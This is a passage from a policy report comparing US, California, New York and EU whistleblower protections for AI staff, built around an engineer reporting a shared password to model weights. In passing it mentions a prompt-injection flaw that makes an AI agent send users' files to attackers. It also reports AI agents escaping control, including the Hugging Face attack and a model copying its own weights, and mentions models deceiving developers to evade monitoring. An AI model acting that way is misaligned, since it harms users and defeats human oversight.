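2. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in a federal court, unless the employee caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can ask for a jury.
3. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. It does not have to be the main reason.
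4. The employer can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.
5. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Employees could easily miss the short first deadline. The bill gives them years to bring a court case, but only after they have gone through the Labor Department. Someone who waited six months before seeing a lawyer could lose the claim at that first step.

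The bill's burdens of proof favour the employee and could have changed the dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If he had proved that OpenAI cited the security memo when it dismissed him, he would probably have shown that the memo contributed to the decision. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed him for the leaked document alone. Under a law like this one, Twitter and Meta would have faced a similar burden in defending their dismissals of Zatko and Baig.

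With double back pay, an engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $900,000 plus interest. However, AI staff often receive much of their pay as equity, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether a dismissed employee can recover unvested equity. They propose that the bill explicitly cover equity.

They also want to bar employers from using an employee's immigration status to retaliate. A foreign engineer who loses their job may have to leave the United States long before a court orders the company to rehire them.

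A company could not use a contract to remove any of these rights or to force the employee into private arbitration before seeking relief. This is central to the sponsors' case for the bill. In the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the senators' main complaint about current practice is that severance agreements and NDAs discourage AI staff from going to the federal government. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged that the bill met almost all of its criteria for a good whistleblower law.

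S. 1792's ban on waivers is weaker than the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal for a company to use a contract to impede reports. The bill would make such a term unenforceable against a protected report but would not forbid companies from including it. An employee who read only the contract might think the term was binding and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a ban modelled on the SEC's rule.

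### The shared password

The bill would cover the engineer with the shared password as soon as the engineer first raised the problem with a manager, because the password could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art model. The engineer could then tell an agency or a member of Congress.

The company could not defeat the claim by showing that the password was legal or that the company had planned to change it. The Act would still protect the report if the weight store had a second lock the engineer didn't know about, as long as the engineer's belief was reasonable.

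This would be a great improvement on the securities laws that Baig relied on, because the engineer would need to explain only what the password opened, a technical question that a security engineer is well qualified to answer.

The bill would protect the engineer's job but would not require anyone to change the password. If the agency did nothing, the engineer could try another agency or a committee of Congress.

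### A model that outsiders can manipulate

Suppose instead that attackers can hide instructions in a web page and make the company's AI agent send them users' files. The company has known about the flaw for two months and has not fixed it. Most engineers would call this a security vulnerability, but it would not count as one under the bill because the attackers do not acquire the model. A flaw that let an intruder alter the weights without copying them would not count either.

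The engineer would have to report the flaw as an AI violation. If the company had assured customers that its agent could resist such attacks, it might have broken federal consumer law by deceiving them. This argument is easier to make under the bill, S. 1792, than under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because the bill covers any violation of federal law in connection with AI.

If no law had been broken, the engineer would have to show a substantial and specific danger. A flaw that let attackers steal holiday photographs would be unlikely to qualify. The case would be much stronger if hospitals used the agent to manage prescriptions and an attacker could change the doses. Even then, the company might have added a filter that blocked some of the attacks, and lawyers could argue for years over whether that was an appropriate response.

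Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for the bill with the Hugging Face break-in. They imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model could escape its test environment and warned the government. The warning would not have been about someone stealing the model, so that employee too would have had to rely on the danger to the public and on OpenAI's failure to deal with it.

Congress could close this gap by extending the definition to lapses that let someone alter or misuse a model. That would also cover many minor problems, because researchers frequently find ways to manipulate released models and most do little damage. A reasonable compromise would cover lapses that could cause serious harm, without requiring the employee to prove that the company responded badly.

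### The meaning of "lawful act"

The bill protects an employee only for a "lawful act" in providing information, and it does not define the phrase. The word "lawful" is clearly meant to exclude, for example, an engineer who broke into a colleague's account to collect evidence, or who copied a model's weights to show that it was possible.

The bill does not let a contract alter the rights it creates, so a company's argument that a report was unlawful because it broke an NDA should fail. Otherwise, any company could cancel those rights by having its staff sign an NDA.

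The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may not cover the engineer with the password, because the engineer may not suspect a violation of law. If the report revealed how the company stored its weights, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected by S. 1792 either. A court would probably resist this reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose of covering lapses that break no law. Still, engineers should not have to risk their jobs to settle the question, and Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

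### Leaks and false alarms

AI companies have argued that whistleblower laws could expose their trade secrets. The bill partly addresses this concern by limiting outside reports to public authorities, but it has no rules on how those authorities must store the reports. Any of the 535 voting members of Congress may receive one, and such reports can leak, as Zatko's did. The Constitution also protects members from being sued over what they say in debate, so a company could do little if one of them read out the details of an unfixed weakness. The bill would be safer if it required Congress and the agencies to accept technical details only through a secure system.

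Employers also worry about unjustified complaints. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, warned that companies may face claims over supposedly biased algorithms, safeguards an employee considers too weak and "other subjective concerns". It acknowledged that the bill would not protect reports made in bad faith. The reasonable-belief test should also deny protection to an employee who raises an alarm without checking obvious facts.

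Another difficulty is that security engineers report lapses as part of their ordinary work. An engineer who reviews access to model weights might record several each week, and each record could count as a protected report. If the company later dismissed that engineer for missing deadlines, the engineer could easily allege that one of the reports had contributed. The company could defend itself with good evidence of the missed deadlines, but it would still have to go through the case.

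Gitau and colleagues' proposal would make this problem worse, because it would presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. That rule would suit a researcher who raises one serious concern in a career, but security engineers report problems so often that almost any dismissal would fall within 90 days of a report. Congress could limit the presumption to reports made to the government, or to problems that the employee had raised more than once.

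None of this is a good reason to leave security staff unprotected. Company records would usually show whether a dismissal followed a routine entry or a warning that embarrassed an executive.

### No designated agency and no award

The bill refers to the "appropriate regulatory official" but does not identify that official. The Labor Department would handle an engineer's complaint about being fired, but it has no particular expertise in protecting model weights. The bill does not require the FBI, CISA or any other agency to assess a report or reply to the person who sent it. The engineer could report to the wrong office, keep full legal protection and see no change in the company's security.

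Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a podcast episode with Charlie Bullock of LawAI, describes the bill as a light-touch way to give the government more information about AI risks. That is fair, because the bill does not regulate how companies build AI or require them to meet a security standard. This light touch helps explain why the bill has support from both parties. But more information will help the government only if someone can use it.

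The bill also offers no financial award. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress usually provides awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. She notes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70 per cent of the civil fraud money the federal government recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. This suggests that awards can attract useful reports, but reporting a weakness that breaks no law would produce no money to share. A fixed payment, similar to a bug bounty, for a serious weakness that the government confirmed would suit security staff better than a share of a fine.

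Luskin also criticizes the bill for not covering an employer's failure to follow its own safety and security rules. This omission matters more to safety researchers than to security engineers. If a company broke its own rule that only named staff could access the model weights, an engineer could still report the exposed weights as a security vulnerability, but a researcher reporting that the company had rushed tests its policy required would have to show a breach of federal law or a substantial danger.

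Under the Act, companies would pay no fine for retaliating. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also suggest prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate. The fine seems more useful, because a large AI company could easily afford double pay for one engineer, while the threat of prison might make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern.

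### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored H.R. 3460, the House companion to S. 1792. In June 2025, more than 20 public interest groups asked Senate leaders to pass the bill. Neither version appears to have reached a vote.

Grassley and Coons therefore turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. Their amendment, number 6115, contained nearly identical protections, and Sayidali and colleagues thought it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But senators file far more amendments than they vote on. The Congressional Record for 23 June 2026 lists other amendments that Grassley offered to the same bill as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had received them but not taken them up.

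On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released what it called the final text of the FY2027 defence bill. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text was 4,110 pages long and that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation. The next day, *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reported that the House and Senate had produced different versions and failed to agree on a compromise.

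Neither report mentions the whistleblower amendment. The procurement and research parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) list no such provision. This is weak evidence that the House left it out, since a rule about private employers would fit better in the division headed "Other Matters". Cole noted that both versions omitted a plan to rename the Defense Department, even though Republicans in both chambers had earlier voted for it. An amendment that the Senate may never have voted on could be omitted even more easily.

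Obernolte has also supported whistleblower protection in a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* says the draft is 269 pages long and would directly affect how employers treat workers who raise concerns about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the whistleblower terms alongside rules on transparency, incident reports and independent verification of frontier models.

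Sayidali and colleagues found that the draft, like S. 1792, used a reasonable-belief test, protected both internal and external reports, and barred agreements that force disputes into arbitration. They still considered S. 1792 the strongest proposal. The draft may have one advantage for security staff. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft's opening part also deals with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. That centre would be a more natural place than the Labor Department to send a report about exposed weights.

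The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought this restriction made it harmful overall. If the restriction covered state protections for AI whistleblowers, staff in California could lose their state right when they gained the federal one.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless the protections become law before then, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

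## California and European Union laws on reports by AI staff

California and the European Union already have laws that do part of what the federal bill proposes. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, protects some staff who report a catastrophic danger. It also makes a large AI developer's published safety rules legally binding, so staff can report a breach of those rules as a breach of the law. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The engineer with the shared password would have a reasonable claim under either law, because both specifically address protecting model weights. A dangerous weakness elsewhere in the company could easily fall outside both laws.

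### Who counts as a covered employee

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since then, because newer models tend to need more computing power and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold.

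SB 53 gives its widest protection to covered employees, meaning staff who are responsible for judging, managing or dealing with the risk of what the law calls critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for that risk. But a court might read the definition more narrowly, to include only a company's safety team, or only the members of that team who deal with catastrophic risks.

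The broader reading seems better because the legislature told courts to interpret the Act liberally, and because keeping intruders away from the weights is the most direct way to prevent the first incident on the Act's list. If courts agree, security engineers will be among the best protected staff at an AI company.

California's law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that some people might abuse wider protection. This is a good argument against letting contractors talk to the press, but a much weaker one against letting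 them talk to the state Attorney General, because that would not give competitors anything.

### Catastrophic risks and broken commitments

A covered employee may report either of two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of anyone's shares does not count towards the $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model:

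- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer could rely on the word "storage", since a shared password is a fault in how the company stores its model. The engineer could argue that a thief might take the weights, strip out the safeguards and use the model to make a biological weapon. That argument is plausible if the company's own tests have shown that the model could help someone make such a weapon, but speculative for a less capable model.

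Thieves might be more likely to use a stolen model for hacking, but LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however much damage they do. LawAI also worries that staff will keep quiet because they can't tell whether a new kind of risk threatens 50 people or 49. The federal bill, S. 1792, avoids this problem by covering any lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art model.

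A covered employee may also report violations of SB 53's other rules, which is probably more useful to the engineer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. If the framework limits access to the stored weights to named individuals, a shared password violates the framework, and therefore the law, even if nobody has stolen anything.

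The company also may not make a materially misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, but a company that had known about the password for two months would find it hard to rely on that exemption. Zatko and Baig had to look for a promise their employers had made to a regulator or investors. SB 53 requires large AI developers, including those not listed on a stock exchange, to make such a promise in public.

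SB 53 protects staff who report that their company has broken its framework, even if no one has been harmed. The San Francisco Public Press described the law more narrowly, writing that it protects staff only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The main weakness of this route is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security. If a company promises only "appropriate controls" on access to its weights, its engineers have little to report. The company may also redact details from the published framework to protect its cybersecurity, though it must keep the full version for five years.

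Employees who are not covered can use this route too, because Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also applies to violations of SB 53. A software developer with no safety duties could therefore report that the password violated the framework, but could not rely on SB 53 to report a catastrophic danger that involved no violation.

### Recipients and contracts

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so SB 53 would not have protected what Korbak told METR.

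The Attorney General is a better recipient for reports that a company has broken a rule than for reports that it has only created a danger. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each failure to comply with its framework. LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when no law has been broken. If an engineer reported a catastrophic risk in that situation, the engineer's job would be protected, but there would be no assurance that anyone would make the company fix the weakness.

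Under California's SB 53, frontier developers may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This goes further than the federal bill, which would only make such a term unenforceable. SB 53's wording is still slightly weaker than the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids any action to "impede" a report. A company could argue that requiring staff to ask permission first, as OpenAI allegedly did, delays a report without preventing it. A court should reject that argument, because the company could prevent the report by refusing permission.

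Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to them every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises SB 53 overall but welcomes the requirement to post rights in workplaces. That requirement should help people like the AI company employee who told AIWI that asking about their company's procedures was uncomfortable.

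### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to make anonymous internal reports. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report.

SB 53 requires the company to pass concerns raised through this channel to its board. If the engineer used it, the board would learn about the password within about three months, even if every manager wanted to hide it. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, said that OpenAI warned him for taking his security concerns to its board himself.

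SB 53 lets any covered employee use the channel in good faith, but it bans retaliation only against those with reasonable cause to believe what they report. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report.

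In a lawsuit over retaliation, the burdens of proof are the same as in the federal bill. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. Such an order might get a dismissed engineer back to work long before a trial. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer.

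### What a company must report in California

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 uses a narrower definition for the incidents that companies must report to the state than for those that determine which employees are covered. A company must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition for employees also includes damage to or loss of property. If a foreign government copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to tell the state. OpenAI would have to report the theft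 only if it later discovered that someone had used the model to injure a person.

This gap is serious because authorities can do most to limit the damage in the first days after a theft, before anyone has used the model. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI would not have qualified either, since the hacker apparently took no weights and hurt nobody.

Companies must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Only the last category does not require harm. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and tests designed to provoke it do not count. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so whether the company had to report it probably depends on whether its agents deceived OpenAI in this way. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported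 it.

Little is known about these reports because companies' incident reports and covered employees' reports are both exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports or to keep a reporting employee's identity confidential. From 2027, the state must publish anonymised annual summaries of both kinds of report.

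### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little direct protection for staff. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March removed that section. Staff will have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it already protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe is unlawful or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike SB 53, this law has no threshold of 50 people, so it may serve an engineer better when a weakness is dangerous but lawful. The RAISE Act helps indirectly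 because it gives companies new duties, and staff can report a breach of those duties as unlawful. For example, companies will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. However, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, uses California's definition of such an incident, under which a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

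### How EU whistleblower law came to cover AI

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. AI was not a listed field, but the AI Act, adopted in 2024, extended the Directive to cover breaches of the Act itself. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date this protection would begin. The EU has since amended the AI Act, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems, but does not appear to have changed that date.

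According to BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations*, people who reported breaches of the AI Act before August had to rely mostly on anonymity. Some could already use the Directive if the breach also violated another law, such as data protection law.

The Directive covers more people than SB 53 does. It includes contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former employees and people who work for a company's suppliers. This explains why OpenAI's reporting policy extends to some of these groups only in the EU. An outside tester whom OpenAI hires as a supplier would have a good argument for protection too.

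A person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. If the company then punishes the person, it must prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to the report.

The most important rule for a security engineer is the AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A shared password that gives access to the weights of such a model may well breach this rule, regardless of what the company has published or whether a thief has used the password.

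### Internal, external and public reports

The Directive encourages, but does not require, people to report internally first when the company can deal with the problem and they don't expect retaliation. The engineer could go directly to a national authority or to the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and have the same protection.

The Directive protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances. A person may go public if they have already reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action, usually within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company. California law offers no comparable protection for someone who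 goes to the press.

The Directive also limits NDAs. People who make a protected report are not liable for breaking a confidentiality rule if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A contract cannot waive these rights. This protection is broader than the American immunity, which covers only trade secret claims, but it does not excuse a crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

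Under the necessity test, the engineer could probably say in public that the company had ignored a serious weakness, but not publish details that would help a thief.

These rules are less useful to staff in California. Each EU country applies the Directive through its own law, and a person dismissed in San Francisco might struggle to persuade a European court to hear the case. An engineer at the same company's Dublin office would be in a much better position. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters are also outside the EU and would face a similar difficulty.

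### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened a secure reporting channel at the end of November 2025, more than eight months before legal protection began. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports and documents in any EU language from people professionally connected to developers of general-purpose models and certain other AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

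People who file a report can stay anonymous and use an inbox to follow it and answer questions. An engineer can therefore start with a general description and send technical details only if asked.

The AI Office also runs a separate complaints channel, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. People who use it must give their names and contact details, so an engineer who chose it by mistake would lose their anonymity at the start.

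A report about exposed weights needs a secure, specialised recipient, and the tool comes closer to providing one than anything in California. The AI Office employs people to assess advanced models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office can act only on breaches of the AI Act. Flaws in ordinary software products come mainly under a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

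### The EU's deadline for stolen weights

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but it doesn't specify a number of days. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, companies that sign the safety and security chapter commit to sending a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code expressly counts the theft of model weights as such a breach, along with cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

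Other incidents have different deadlines: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Companies also promise an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The EU handles stolen weights much better than California does, because a company that follows the code reports a theft even if nobody has been hurt. However, the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has not promised to meet the five-day deadline. The code also does not require a company to report a weakness that nobody has exploited.

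### The shared password under both laws

The table assumes that the engineer is a covered employee under SB 53, works for a large frontier developer, and could bring a case in the relevant place.

| Situation | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The password breaks a specific promise in the company's published framework | Protected report to the Attorney General | Probably protected, if the AI Act applies to the model |
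| The company promised little, and the main danger is that criminals would use the model for hacking | Probably not protected | Probably protected, if the password makes the model's security inadequate |
| The model is unreleased and the company has never offered it in Europe | Depends on the framework and the danger | Uncertain |
| A thief has copied the weights, but nobody is hurt | Staff may report a broken framework; SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft | The company must report within five days if it signed the code; staff may report the security breach |
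| The password opens only salary records | Not covered by SB 53 | Not covered by the AI Act, but perhaps a breach of data protection law |

The third row matters because the engineer's password gives access to unreleased weights. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. But under the code of practice, companies should manage a model's risks from early in its development, and a company may use an unreleased model to build products it already sells in Europe. A company would therefore have a serious argument that the Act did not yet apply, and the engineer could not be sure whether it did. In California, the framework must cover unreleased models.

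Under both laws, the engineer has to connect the weakness to a legal duty or a very large disaster. In the earlier example, attackers can trick an AI agent into sending them users' files. That flaw would probably not threaten 50 lives or violate a framework about catastrophic risk. In the EU, it might break data protection law, but it would not necessarily mean that the company had failed to protect the model itself adequately. Until the flaw causes harm, the engineer might have no clear right to report it under either SB 53 or the AI Act.

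### Enforcement and lawsuits by late 2026

No employee is publicly known to have made a report under SB 53, and no court appears to have decided who counts as covered. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and SpaceX for retaliation in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim had wanted stronger safeguards for the chatbot Grok, and says a supervisor dismissed him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The dismissal was in September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect.

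Kim alleges in his lawsuit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. California's older law requires his claim to have some connection with lawbreaking. If the same events happened today, a covered employee could argue directly that the company had created a catastrophic risk.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had used indirect tests and expert judgement to assess the model's ability to work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that OpenAI was treating a clear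 requirement as ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it could be for staff to prove a breach of a framework that their employer wrote and interprets. A rule about who may access stored model weights would be less open to dispute than one about a model's autonomy.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues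 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Neither report mentions SB 53. Bonta may have chosen the older laws because they cover more of OpenAI's conduct. Few of the 80 incidents are likely to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An employee who knew the larger number could have given it to Bonta before his office began investigating in September. SB 53 would have protected that disclosure if the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI's public statements about managing catastrophic risk were materially misleading.

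Four non-profit groups filed a separate case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the older law. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, so private groups need another legal basis to sue.

The European Commission does not appear to have said how many people have used its whistleblower tool, or to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model. In early December 2026, it had held the power to fine these developers for only four months.

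## Laws that make companies report software flaws to governments

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. China's rules, in force since 2021, require companies to report product flaws to a government ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The United States relies mainly on voluntary reports, but its agencies also find flaws themselves and sometimes keep them secret to use for spying.

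These rules cover ordinary software and place duties on companies more than on individual staff. They also provide evidence of what can happen when a government holds details of flaws that have no fix yet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a Windows flaw secret but lost control of it, and attackers used it to disrupt British hospitals. In China, an office of the state security ministry is one of the organisations that can receive reported flaws. The EU's system has been running for only three months, so there is little evidence about it yet.

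### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in December 2027. It is separate from the rules on reporting incidents that involve AI models. Companies must report flaws that are being actively exploited. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of such a flaw, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A company therefore doesn't have to report a flaw that a friendly researcher has demonstrated if no attacker is known to have used it. Companies must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, such as an intruder planting malicious code in a software update.

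The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an official guide to the duty, gives these deadlines:

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | 24 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | Within a month |

The company files its report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national computer security team in the country where the company has its main establishment, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) requires the national team to pass the report on without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting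 Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that look after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop it.

Brombach wrote on 3 September that ENISA's reporting platform was not yet available. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that it was live. ENISA does not appear to have published figures on the reports it has received.

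The duty to report depends on what a company knows. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, companies need not search their old products for exploited flaws, but a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting deadline running. A message from one of the company's own engineers presumably can too. An engineer who reports an attack in writing therefore also records when the company knew, which would make a missed deadline easier to prove.

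An AI company's desktop app would probably count as a product. If criminals were hiding instructions in web pages to make the app send them users' files, the company would have to report the flaw even if it had no fix. The shared password that opens a store of unreleased weights would probably fall outside the Act. According to Brombach, a weakness in a company's internal systems counts only if it compromises, or could compromise, products in use. Copying the weights would not affect a product. The Act would be more likely to apply if the same password let an intruder alter the app's next update.

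### The 2023 open letter and the final law

On 3 October 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, 56 security experts wrote to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Spanish government, asking the EU to reconsider its rules on reporting flaws (R Street, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). They included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, who works at Google, and staff of several security companies.

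The signatories objected to the 24-hour deadline because it would often force companies to report a flaw before they could fix it. Dozens of agencies would then share "a real-time database of software with unmitigated vulnerabilities", according to SC Magazine's *EU urged to reconsider Cyber Resilience Act's breach reporting within 24 hours*. The signatories expected the database to attract hackers. Their other main fear was that governments would use the flaws for intelligence or surveillance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*. EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter, warned that governments might add reported flaws to their "offensive arsenals". Other campaign groups had made much the same case that June in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023).

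None of the recipients appears to have published a reply. The EU kept the 24-hour deadline when it adopted the Act in 2024, but the final law and a later regulation deal with some of the objections. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the national team that first receives a report may delay sharing it if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and restrictions on handling would not solve the problem. One of these conditions must also apply:

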